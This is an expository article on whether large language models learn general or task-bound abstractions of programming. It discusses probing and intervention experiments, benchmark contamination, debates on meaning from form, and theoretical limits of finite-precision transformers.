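# Whether large language models learn general or task-bound abstractions of programming

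## What it means to learn a general programming concept

Large language models are neural networks that learn from text to predict what comes next, and they now write working programs in many programming languages. Researchers disagree about how they do it. A model may have learned concepts, such as a running total or a search, that it can apply in any language, or it may have learned a very large number of patterns, each tied to the kind of code it came from.

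A small task makes the difference concrete: add up the decimal digits of a whole number, so that 472 gives 13. In Python, one way to do it is this:

```python
def digit_sum(n):
    total = 0
    while n > 0:
        total += n % 10
        n //= 10
    return total
```

In Haskell, a language built around functions instead of changing variables, it might look like this:

```haskell
digitSum :: Integer -> Integer
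digitSum 0 = 0
digitSum n = n `mod` 10 + digitSum (n `div` 10)
```

The Python program runs a loop. The expression `n % 10` is the remainder after division by ten, which is the last digit, and `n //= 10` removes that digit. The Haskell function takes the last digit the same way but then calls itself on the shorter number.

A model that can write a digit-sum program in both Python and Haskell might store two unconnected routines, one for each language. Or it might store a single internal state that represents "sum of the digits" and use other machinery to supply the language. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), whose test tasks in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* include digit sums, point out that both arrangements support the same predictions, though storing the shared part once takes less space. The finished programs therefore cannot show which arrangement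 a model uses. A model could also combine the two, for instance with one state for Python and Java and a separate one for Haskell.

An *abstraction* here is a model's internal representation of what different programs share, such as an algorithm, separate from how each program is written. It is *general* if the model can use it in languages, programs or tasks other than the ones it learned from, and *task-bound* if the model can use it only in settings close to those. Most real cases probably fall between the two.

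### How a language model produces a program

A model reads and writes tokens, short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 4, a family of models used in several of the experiments on code, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Its tokenizer preserves whitespace, which carries meaning in Python, and splits numbers into digits, so 472 becomes three tokens.

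The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. During training, the penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. At p = 0.5 the penalty is 0.69, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.01. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define it, to lower the average penalty. Any internal arrangement that predicts well can achieve this, whether or not it includes a general programming concept.

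Gemma 4 and most of its rivals are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network transforms the vector at each position separately. The attention step uses a query vector q for the current position, and a key k and a value v for each position it can attend to. It weights each position in proportion to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the number of entries in k, and returns the weighted sum of the values. This lets a model that is about to write the body of `digitSum` use the word "digits" from a request many lines earlier. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay in memory while the model writes, so experimenters can alter them there. In all but the smallest Gemma 4 model, each run of five layers that attend only to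 a window of recent tokens is followed by one that attends to the whole text.

The model computes next-token probabilities from the last layer's vector, adds one token to the text and starts again. The vectors, keys and values are all *activations*, numbers that the model computes anew for each text, unlike its weights. If a model has an abstraction of digit-summing, it must show up in the activations when the model processes a digit sum.

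*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of how a language model is trained beyond raw text. It describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then trained in further stages with more code, mathematics and long documents. The model was then fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning for the 7-billion-parameter version that reasons before answering used about 2.3 million examples, some 670,000 of them about coding. Roughly 70% of the coding examples came from a single collection of Python algorithm problems. The digit-sum question therefore matters in practice, since a model with task-bound abstractions would improve much less at Haskell from these examples.

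Reinforcement learning is the last stage of training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, describes a generator that writes many attempts at each problem and a trainer that updates the weights based on how the attempts fared. For code, the reward can come from running the program, and *InCoder-32B-Thinking* (2026) cites earlier research showing that real execution results work well as a reward. Next-token prediction trains a model to match a program's text, whereas a reward from tests depends on what the program does, however it is written. But because tests check only the outputs, they favour one stored idea over two only if the single idea also produces better programs.

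Many current models write reasoning text before they answer, including Olmo 3 Think and, in one of its modes, Gemma 4. Such a model can work through 472 digit by digit, or draft the function in Python and translate the draft into Haskell. Its ability to write correct Haskell may then depend more on the written steps than on an internal state common to both languages. Christensen and colleagues switch reasoning off for this sort of experiment.

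### Syntax, semantics and algorithm

A program's syntax is its form, down to the brackets and indentation, and its semantics is what it does when it runs. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) defines semantics precisely using traces. A trace is the sequence of states that a program passes through on a given input, and the program's meaning is the collection of all its traces. For the Python function above with input 472, the successive values of `n` and `total` are (472, 0), (47, 2), (4, 9) and (0, 13).

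The algorithm is a level of description between a program's text and its result. In Python, `sum(int(c) for c in str(n))` converts the number to a string and adds up its digits. It gives the same answers as the remainder method for every non-negative whole number, but uses no division. Models write both kinds of program. Christensen and colleagues reproduce examples of each, including a Rust loop and an OCaml recursion that use remainders, and a Haskell program that goes through the number's printed characters.

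*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* separates programs, algorithms and functions into levels. Many programs can express one algorithm, and many algorithms can compute one function, as quicksort and mergesort both sort a list. The boundaries between these levels are hard to draw, because requiring identical code is too strict a test of sameness and requiring only identical input and output is too loose. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) illustrates the second problem with a fast method for finding a minimum spanning tree (the cheapest set of links that connects a network) and a brute-force search that returns the same results. An earlier paper with the same title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), questions whether a single notion of sameness exists. Competent programmers can disagree even about whether two procedures are the same when they do the same calculation but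 format the output differently.

The digit-sum programs add the same digits in different orders. The Python loop adds 2, then 7, then 4. The Haskell function recurses down to zero first, then adds 4, 7, and 2 on the way back. Whether these are one algorithm or two is partly a matter of taste, so any experiment on "shared algorithms" depends on the experimenter's choice. Christensen and colleagues treat the function a program computes, its language, and its strategy (loop or recursion) as separate.

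No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function, so researchers run tests instead. Christensen and colleagues use six per program. For something as simple as a digit sum, six well-chosen inputs are good evidence that two programs match.

### Four senses of "general"

People who call a model's grasp of programming general can mean quite different things by it.

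*Sharing across languages* means that the model uses the same internal state whether it writes a digit sum in Python, Haskell or Rust. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), for example, looks for individual units that respond to several languages rather than one.

*Robustness to change* means that a model can still apply the concept when the wording or the rules change. New wording is the easier test, such as a request to "add the figures of n together" or variables with meaningless names. New rules are harder. Suppose the task asks for the sum of the digits in base 8. The number 472 is 730 in base 8, so the answer is 10. A model with a general concept only needs to replace ten with eight in both places where the program divides, while a model with a task-bound pattern is likely to write the familiar base-10 program, which returns 13.

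*Use in a new language* means that the model can apply the concept in a language it has never or hardly seen, given a description of that language's rules. A model can do this in more than one way. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) concerns coding agents, which are models that can edit files, run programs and try again. Metaprogramming means writing programs that write programs. For example, an agent might use a familiar language to write a program that generates code in Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language of eight one-character commands. That agent has clearly used its knowledge, but it may not have an abstraction that applies to Brainfuck directly.

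*Effect beyond programming* means that what a model learns from code affects how it does tasks other than programming. For example, learning to track the variable `total` through a loop might help a model keep track of who holds which object in a story.

A model may generalize in one of these senses but not in the others. An internal state that it uses for ten programming languages may still depend on the phrase "sum of the digits" and fail when the task is paraphrased. A model with no state shared across languages can still handle a new one by translating step by step in its reasoning text. Training on code might also improve a model's answers to logic puzzles without involving any programming concept, for example by teaching it to lay out its work more clearly.

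### Why a high benchmark score settles none of them

The usual measure of coding ability is the pass rate, the share of problems for which a model's program passes all the tests. Ettinger and colleagues report that the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model reaches 91.5% on an extended version of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. This score reflects a real ability, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the same internal state when it works in Haskell. A fixed list of questions also doesn't test how the model handles changed rules, unseen languages or anything outside programming.

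The problems may also closely resemble the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all its later training data for semantic duplicates, items that pose or solve the same task in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, another Python benchmark, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from the site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

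They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on reworded duplicates of half of MBPP, and accuracy on the other half rose from 46.4% to 53.6%. They use the term "shallow generalization" for a gain that reaches the rest of a benchmark but not related benchmarks, which is close to what task-bound means here. In their experiments on two sets of reasoning puzzles, related benchmarks did not improve. After training on the MBPP duplicates, however, accuracy on HumanEval also rose, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Every figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the rise within MBPP could be chance, but the rise on HumanEval is harder to dismiss. Exposure to similar problems can therefore teach something that applies beyond those problems, though in this case still within short Python exercises.

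Testing models on new problems partly avoids the risk that they saw the problems in training. LiveCodeBench collects contest problems by date, so researchers can test a model only on those published after its training data ends. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the latest version of LiveCodeBench stops at April 2025, so it has no such problems for models trained on later data.

Even a clean score would not show which method a model used. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. People would do this with simple carries, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers identified that method only afterwards, by examining the network's internal workings.

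### What each kind of experiment can establish

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind checks whether w·h + b is positive, where h is the activation vector and w and b are fitted to labelled examples. One could fit a probe to tell digit sums from digit products while a model writes Python, then apply it unchanged while the model writes Haskell. If it still works, the activations encode the distinction in a form common to both languages. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that the probe has to be simple, because a powerful one can make the result trivial by computing the property itself. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) repeats a caution from earlier research that the model may not use a property that a probe can read.

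An *intervention* tests whether a model uses an abstraction by changing its activations and observing what it writes. Christensen and colleagues take the average internal state for one function, subtract the average state for another, and add the difference to the state of a model that is about to write the second function. To turn a sum into a product, for example, the edited state is Z + Δ, where Δ = Z̄(product) − Z̄(sum). They can compute Δ without using the language the model will write in. If a Δ computed from other languages makes the model write a correct digit product in Haskell, then the state represents the function in a form that Haskell shares with those languages, and the model uses it. Failure is much less informative, because the abstraction may be somewhere the edit did not reach.

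*Behavioural tests* vary the task without examining the model's internals. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) perturbs the inputs of coding benchmarks and measures how sensitive each model's output is to the changes. The median sensitivity was about 0.2 to 0.4 for writing code and 0.4 to 0.7 for writing tests. High sensitivity may mean that success depends on the familiar form of the task. Behavioural tests suit commercial models, whose activations outsiders usually cannot inspect, and they are directly relevant to robustness and to use in new languages. However, they cannot show whether a model has stored one idea or two that work equally well.

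In a *training experiment*, the researcher controls what the model learns and then checks where else the learning appears. Christensen and colleagues, for example, fine-tune models on nine Python examples of a function with an invented name and then ask for the function in nine other languages. One of these functions, "vantril", counts the distinct digits of a number. The name cannot have appeared in the model's earlier training, so a correct Haskell version shows that something transferred from Python. But the model may have learned only that a new word refers to a computation it could already write in every one of those languages, since counting distinct digits is a familiar exercise.

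## The competing claims and what each predicts

A model that learns "vantril" from Python examples and then writes it in Haskell could do this in more than one way. Researchers hold three main views about what models usually do.

The *shared-concept view* is that a model represents a computation once and reuses it across languages, because sharing makes code easier to predict. Christensen and colleagues hold this view. Jin and Rinard defend the more limited claim that next-token prediction alone can lead a model to represent both what a program does and how it is written. Their claim supports the shared-concept view.

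The *surface-form view* is that models learn regularities in how people write code and rely on familiar symbols. In *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, Veres (2022) proposes calling LLMs "corpus models" because they capture the character of their training texts. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test eleven models and conclude that the models often follow prior associations with symbols instead of the rules in the prompt.

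The *expression-gap view* is that models learn general concepts but can reliably turn them into working programs only in languages they know well. In *Syntax Without Semantics*, Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues (2026) credit models with "language-agnostic algorithmic understanding" that the models cannot express in an unfamiliar language.

### Whether text alone can teach what programs do

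The dispute began with natural language. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. For Java, they take the meaning relation to be a set of pairs (e, i), where e is a program and i is the function it computes from inputs to outputs. For `digit_sum`, e is the program's text and i is the function that maps, for example, 472 to 13.

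Bender and Koller imagine a language model that is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and is then asked to run a program. They agree that this request is unfair, because a system needs to know what Java programs mean to work out their results, and the model has seen only the programs themselves. An outsider could not learn from a program's text that `%` gives a remainder. They argue that the model therefore cannot learn how programs relate to their meanings, and that more text of the same kind would not help.

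Their better-known example is an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the correspondents. It can manage small talk but cannot help when the other correspondent asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, because it has never connected the words to actual sticks or bears.

The obvious reply is that real code is not pure form in this sense, because programmers write tests, such as `assert digit_sum(472) == 13`, that state what a program should return. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get meaning from tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them. This is the weakest step in their argument, because training already penalizes a next-token model for getting the 13 wrong, and anything that helps it compute digit sums will lower that penalty. Jin and Rinard tested this by training a model on programs preceded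 by inputs and outputs, without giving it any special means of using them. They found traces of the programs' intermediate states in its activations. Since every program in the training set came with correct examples, the experiment does not test Bender and Koller's stricter case of code with no examples.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, prove that tests could in principle teach a learner to represent the values of expressions in any language where an expression keeps the same value wherever it appears, as `2+6` does in plain arithmetic. Their idealised learner can ask, without limit, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. To represent an expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value, then records that string's position. Expressions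 with equal values get the same number, so the number can stand in for the value.

This method fails for variables, because `n` in `digit_sum` is 472 at one moment and 47 at the next. To show that the problem is serious, Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages based on Python. Each contains a constant M, which is either some whole number or infinity, and programs that check whether n < M for various values of n. If every check so far has come out true, M may be infinite or just larger than every n the learner has tried, and no finite number of further checks can rule out the second possibility. So no single procedure can recover the meaning of every language in the family.

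This theorem concerns exact recovery in the worst case. A model can fall short of that standard and still be right about nearly all the programs people write. Jin and Rinard also object that the proof relies on strong assumptions that their own setting does not satisfy. The positive result is equally far from practice, since no collection of code contains the answers to every question a learner might ask.

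Bender and Koller's argument applies to fewer models now than it did in 2020. Reinforcement learning with rewards from running programs supplies the link between code and results that their imagined Java model lacks, and they accept that a learner could acquire meaning from such data. More importantly for the question of general abstractions, their conclusion is compatible with a model sharing abstractions across languages. They discuss translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no paired sentences. Bender and Koller write that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their thesis, though it might instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. Similarly, a model could have one internal state for digit sums in Python and Haskell without, by their definition, knowing what either program means.

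*To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020) explains why evidence has rarely moved either side. As a claim about behaviour, the thesis is only that there is *some* test that a system trained only on form would fail. A system that passes one test might still fail a harder one, and a failure may only mean that the test required something other than likely text, which is all the system had learned to produce. The narrower claims about code are easier to test because they concern specific changes to specific programs.

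### Why sharing might make prediction cheaper

Christensen and colleagues argue for shared concepts on the grounds of compression. To predict code well, a model has to keep track of which function the program is computing. If this takes d dimensions of the model's internal state and the function occurs in K languages, separate copies would take Kd dimensions, so sharing one copy saves (K − 1)d.

They expect the state for a whole task to be approximately a sum:

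Z ≈ Z₀ + Z_F(f) + Z_L(λ) + Z_S(s)

Here f is the function, λ the language and s the strategy (loop or recursion), and Z₀ is common to all tasks. A hundred functions in ten languages would then need 110 separate contributions for function and language, rather than 1,000 states, one for each pair. If only the function changes, from sum to product, the language and strategy terms cancel and the difference between the two states is Z_F(product) − Z_F(sum). That difference should be the same in every language, so an edit computed from other languages ought to work in Haskell too.

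The argument shows that sharing would be useful, but not that training produces it. The training penalty depends on prediction errors, not on the number of dimensions used, so it does not directly push a model with spare dimensions to use fewer. Christensen and colleagues report a small model that predicted almost perfectly yet had no reusable state where they looked for one. They also say that their results do not establish why large models have such states. Sharing also saves fewer dimensions where languages do things differently. Iteration differs somewhat between Java and Haskell, for example, and the authors allow for a language-dependent correction to Z_S.

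Jin and Rinard test a rival explanation rather than arguing from compression. Under this explanation, which they call the syntactic record, the model stores only the inputs and the tokens it has written, and the probe computes what the program does. If so, a new probe should be able to learn altered meanings for the same commands equally well from the same activations. They found that the new probe did worse.

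Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, suggest more generally that abstractions may emerge because they are useful compressions for prediction. Their evidence comes from invented rules for natural language. They present it as proof that some abstraction exists, but don't identify it. They also point out that "pattern matching" can describe almost anything a model does, so the dispute is about how abstract the patterns are.

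### Dependence on familiar symbols

Veres's argument is mainly about linguistic theory. Neural networks write valid code, and programming languages have exact grammars by design, so a network's success with a language cannot show that the language has no grammar. Veres is responding to some researchers who take the success of neural networks as a sign that human language needs no grammar.

Veres bases the claim about models on a contrast with symbolic systems. In logic, "P and Q" implies P whatever P and Q are, because the rule applies to the structure of the expression. Veres argues that a network infers P from "P and Q" because training associated the two, and that it may fail on unfamiliar material, such as a digit sum in base 8. Veres concludes that models' knowledge of semantics is "either absent or very limited", citing studies in which models wrote programs that were nearly always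 valid but often computed the wrong thing.

Those studies tested models from 2021, which current models have long surpassed. The reasoning also has a gap, because Veres allows that networks represent hierarchical structure by some means other than a grammar. If those means work on new material, they may amount to an abstraction in the sense that matters here.

Thimmaiah and colleagues test this more directly by giving a model the formal rules of a small C-like language in which `+` means subtraction. A model that follows the rules should evaluate `2+2` as 0. In a second version, they replace the operators with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen. The rules define the symbols in both versions, but only the swapped operators conflict with what the model has learned. The swap usually lowered accuracy more than the unfamiliar letters did, and the old associations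 are the likely cause. However, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept nearly all its accuracy on short programs written by people.

A model could have a general concept of addition and still use it whenever it sees the sign `+`, so a strong link between the two does not show how the model represents addition. People who know arithmetic well would also make mistakes if someone swapped the plus and minus signs. The test is good evidence against the claim that the model can rebind any symbol at will, but weaker evidence against the claim that it has general concepts.

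### The right algorithm in a broken program

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues at AWS AI Labs base their argument on PyLang, an invented language with C-like braces and semicolons but no `for` loops or standard library. Models learned its grammar quickly, so the researchers rule out syntax as the main obstacle. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved a problem in Python but failed in PyLang, its two programs usually followed the same algorithm, as judged by a second model. Examples of how to do things in PyLang helped more than any other addition to the prompt, including hints about the problem. The researchers conclude that the model could work out a solution but could not write it correctly in PyLang.

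The same facts could also mean that the model recalls a Python solution and transcribes it line by line, which would also produce matching algorithms and clumsy code. The concept would then be specific to Python, and only the translation would be new. This explanation fits the authors' smaller, fine-tuned models less well, because those models often chose different algorithms in the two languages. The authors also found that the activations of two fine-tuned models were very similar, but they acknowledge that geometric similarity does not guarantee that the models work in the same way.

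The view also risks explaining away any failure as a problem of expression. It is testable only if there is evidence besides a working program that the model had the right algorithm.

### What prominent researchers and laboratories have said

Public remarks about breadth are usually less precise than these arguments, and they become outdated quickly. In a passage that Merrill and colleagues quote from the 2020 GPT-3 paper, OpenAI's researchers warned that scaling up such models might eventually run into the limits of the pretraining objective. Six years later, the AWS researchers credited pretraining with far more when they claimed language-agnostic understanding, though they stressed its limits in practice.

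Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*. Calcalist reports that he compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at it but fails to generalise. People learn from far fewer examples than models do, so a model could share its concepts across ten languages and still generalise far worse than people. His remark therefore supports the surface-form view less clearly than it first seems to.

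In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, explained why he had found coding agents "net unhelpful" for nanochat, his small project for training a chat model. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that agents are very good at boilerplate and at things that occur often on the internet, but that nanochat is a fairly unique repository. In the same conversation he agreed that agents were not very good at code nobody had written before.

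His working habits changed within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself to delegating about 80% of it to agents, and that the shift came in December. In a 2026 interview with the investment firm Sequoia, quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said he could not remember when he had last corrected the newest models. These statements replace his low opinion of agents as everyday tools but not his explanation, because they concern how much he delegates and not how unusual the code is. Agents could have improved by learning more general concepts, by training on more examples, or by making better use of feedback from running programs.

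### Where the views disagree

The shared-concept and expression-gap views make similar predictions about a model's internals but different ones about the programs it writes in an unfamiliar language. The surface-form and expression-gap views both predict that those programs will fail, but only the expression-gap view predicts that the algorithm behind them will be sound. Tests with changed rules mainly distinguish the shared-concept view from the other two. A model could also fit one view for digit sums and another for less common tasks.

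The table states each view in a strong form to make the differences clear. The predictions about real projects are extrapolations, because the main experiments behind all three views used short, self-contained programs.

| Evidence | Shared-concept view | Surface-form view | Expression-gap view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probes | A simple probe fitted on some languages reads the algorithm in others | Probes depend on names and symbols, or do the interpreting themselves | A probe reads the right algorithm even when the program the model writes is wrong |
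| Interventions | An edit computed from other languages changes the function and leaves the language alone | Edits work only between similar languages and similar wordings | Edits work in familiar languages; in an unfamiliar one they change the algorithm, but the code often fails |
| Changed rules | Small losses once the prompt states the new rule | Large losses, and larger for familiar symbols with new meanings than for new symbols | A sound plan, with slips back into the old notation |
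| Unseen languages | Pass rates approach those in familiar languages once the model knows the syntax | Valid syntax, but often the wrong algorithm; success depends on resemblance to known languages | The right algorithm with faulty details; examples of usage help more than hints about the problem |
| Real projects | Success depends little on how common the type of code is | Good results on boilerplate and poor ones on unusual code | Good plans for unusual code, with local errors that the agent can often fix after running it |

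## What finite precision allows a transformer to represent

All three views assume that a transformer can represent a computation in a general form. Whether it can is partly a theoretical question, because a real model stores each weight and activation in a limited number of bits. If those bits were too few to represent an algorithm, the model could not use one representation of it for both Python and Haskell.

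### Modelling a transformer with b bits per number

Theorists usually assume that all of a transformer's numbers come from a finite set, and that the transformer rounds the result of every operation to a number in that set. With b bits per number, the set has at most 2^b members, and b is called the transformer's *precision*. The transformer reads a string of n symbols and answers yes or no to a question about it, such as whether its brackets balance.

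The results depend heavily on how b grows with n. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) distinguishes constant, logarithmic and polynomial precision. Constant precision stays the same however long the input is. Logarithmic precision grows in proportion to log n, a natural choice because it takes about log₂ n bits to write down a position in the text, or 20 bits for a million tokens. Using a fixed multiple of b bits for internal computation in parts of the model does not change which problems the model can solve.

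Unlimited precision would give a transformer unrealistic power, because a single number could hold a program's whole memory. For example, the list 1, 0, 1, 1 could be stored as the decimal 0.1011, and the model could put another 1 at the front by adding 1 and dividing by ten, which gives 0.11011. With unlimited precision and unlimited reasoning text, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that researchers widely regard arbitrary precision as unrealistic.

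### AC0 and TC0

Theorists usually compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A transformer resembles a circuit of fixed depth because it has a fixed number of layers and each layer processes all positions in parallel.

*AC0* is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using NOT gates plus AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length n. *TC0* also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

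AC0 includes some tasks that look sequential, such as adding two long numbers. A position receives a carry if some earlier position produces one and every position in between passes it on, and a circuit can check this for all positions at once. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists multi-digit addition among the tasks a fixed-depth transformer cannot compute in one pass, but the circuit bounds do not support this claim.

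AC0 circuits cannot count. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that no AC0 circuit family can compute majority, so none can compute digit sums either. If every digit of a number is 0 or 1, its digit sum is the number of ones, and comparing that sum with half the number of digits would give the majority. TC0 circuits can compute both majority and digit sums.

Kolaitis and Sengupta report that in a single pass, constant-precision transformers recognise only languages in AC0, and logarithmic-precision transformers only languages in TC0. The proofs replace each arithmetic operation with a small circuit. Since the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit also has fixed depth. Logarithmic precision requires majority gates because attention can average up to n values, where n is the input length. At constant precision, by contrast, a model cannot spread its attention evenly over a very long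 text. Both bounds are nearly tight, because the two kinds of transformer can compute everything in AC0 and TC0 respectively if their vectors' length can grow polynomially with n.

A constant-precision transformer cannot add up the digits of arbitrarily long numbers in one pass. Writing a `digit_sum` function is a different task, because the program is a few lines long no matter how long its input is.

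Some conclusions people draw from these bounds are still conjectures. AC0 is provably smaller than TC0. Researchers believe TC0 is also smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time, but Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed this as an open question in August 2026. If TC0 and P were equal, the TC0 bound would not exclude any polynomial-time computation.

### What a fixed-precision model can track in a program

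Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, study a stricter model, whose weights, vector length and precision are the same for inputs of every length. It uses ordinary softmax attention to earlier positions but has no information about each token's position. They prove that it recognises exactly the languages definable in a logic whose only operator for time is ◇ψ, meaning "ψ held at some earlier position". For example, ◇(`return` ∧ ◇`def`) means that a `return` has appeared after a `def`. Nesting the operator also allows counting up to a fixed limit, such as checking that a token has appeared at least three times.

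An equivalent description uses finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and read one symbol at a time. The transformer can recognise whatever such an automaton can recognise without returning to a state it has left. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives the intuitive reason that the model cannot remove a new activation once it has added it to its memory of keys and values.

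A model of this kind can track whether a file has imported a module or ever assigned a variable. But it cannot track the current value of the variable `done` in programs of every length, because `done` can switch between true and false. It cannot determine whether the number of quotation marks so far is odd, which would show whether the current position is inside a string. It cannot even check brackets that nest only one level deep, because that requires returning to a "nothing open" state after each pair.

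Even the operator ◇ is hard to implement with rounding. At fixed precision, only a bounded number of attention weights can be above zero. If attention spreads evenly over more matching positions than this bound, all the weights round to zero and the model misses the symbol. Li and Cotterell solve this with a second layer. Suppose the bound is one position, and the symbol occurs at positions 1, 3 and 5. The first layer detects an earlier occurrence from positions 2 and 3, but not from 4 and 5, which each have two earlier occurrences. The model then marks position 3, the only one that both has the symbol and has detected an earlier one. The second layer attends only to marked positions, so it succeeds at 4 and 5. Together, the two layers give the right answer at every position.

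They also trained transformers on a series of artificial languages and tested them on strings longer than the training examples. The models were 100% accurate on languages that a transformer can represent according to the theory, and consistently made errors on the others.

Most current models do encode position, usually with rotary encodings, which rotate the query and key vectors by angles that depend on position. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete et al., 2026) proves that angles with a fixed period would add modular counting, such as telling odd positions from even ones. Conventional angles never repeat, and add only the ability to look back a fixed number of positions, up to a limit that depends on precision. This is enough to find the latest assignment to `done` if it is nearby. In the paper's experiments, no model with conventional angles generalised to longer strings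 of alternating symbols, equivalent to `()()()`.

### An equality test that needs every bit

These theorems do not distinguish 8 bits of precision from 16, since both are constants. *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) shows that a single bit can matter. For every p, it describes a comparison of two strings that a one-layer transformer can carry out with p bits of precision but not with p − 1. The strings y and z have m = 2p − 1 bits each, and y, read as a number, never exceeds z. The transformer has one attention head, whose output is a single number.

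The impossibility proof imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who run the transformer together. Alice holds the tokens for y, and Bob holds those for z. The attention output is a fraction:

output = Σ exp(q·kⱼ) vⱼ / Σ exp(q·kⱼ)

1. Alice computes her tokens' share of the numerator and the denominator, and sends both numbers to Bob. With p − 1 bits each, her message has 2p − 2 bits.
2. Bob adds his own share, divides, and finishes the transformer's computation. If the transformer works, he now knows whether y = z.
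3. There are 2^(2p−1) possible strings y, but only 2^(2p−2) possible messages. Two different strings must therefore produce the same message.
4. Suppose Bob holds the larger of those two strings. The right answer is "equal" if Alice holds that string too and "different" if she holds the smaller one, yet Bob gives the same answer both times.

With p = 8, for example, the strings have 15 bits, so there are 32,768 of them. Two 7-bit numbers allow only 16,384 messages.

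To show that p bits are enough, Chakrabarti and colleagues build a transformer that compares the first halves of y and z in the numerator of the fraction and the second halves in the denominator. The numerator is the first half of y minus the first half of z, plus 1, so it equals 1 if these halves match and is zero or negative otherwise. To get the denominator, the transformer flips every bit of y's second half and adds z's second half. If the second halves match, the sum is all ones. For example, 0110 flipped is 1001, and 1001 + 0110 = 1111. If the first halves match but the second halves do not, the sum is larger.

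We can learn little about large models from this result. With H heads, d output numbers per head and p bits per number, the same argument rules out exact comparison of m-bit strings in one layer only when H(d + 1)p is less than m. For 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the strings must be longer than 66,048 bits.

Small experiments in the same paper also show that the bound predicts accuracy only loosely. They used a layer with H = 2 and d = 4 that was quantised after training, meaning its numbers were stored in fewer bits. At 8 bits, H(d + 1)p is 80, so the layer cannot compare all 100-bit strings exactly, yet its average accuracy was 94%. At 4 bits, the value is 40, so the bound permits exact comparison of 15-bit strings, but accuracy on them was only 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

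### Sums that depend on order

Real models mostly use floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of leading digits and an exponent. The sum of several floating-point numbers can depend on the order in which they are added. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

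Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, show that floating-point arithmetic changes what a transformer can represent. If a transformer has no positional encoding and tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, reordering the input under exact arithmetic only reorders the outputs. Under floating-point arithmetic, rounding errors depend on the order of addition, so they can reveal the order of distinct tokens, except for the first two, because x₁ + x₂ always equals x₂ + x₁. A model that relied on this would be fragile, since another machine might add the same numbers in a different order.

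Finite precision also limits a transformer's ability to count how many times a token occurred, because a total eventually stops growing if the model keeps adding the same number to it. Park and colleagues study functions for which reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. If p is the number of stored fraction bits, floating-point transformers can represent all of these functions for up to 6 × 2^p − 2 tokens, but not all of them for 9 × 2^p tokens or more. These limits are 766 and 1,152 tokens for bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with 7 fraction bits, and 46 and 72 tokens for an 8-bit format with 3 fraction bits.

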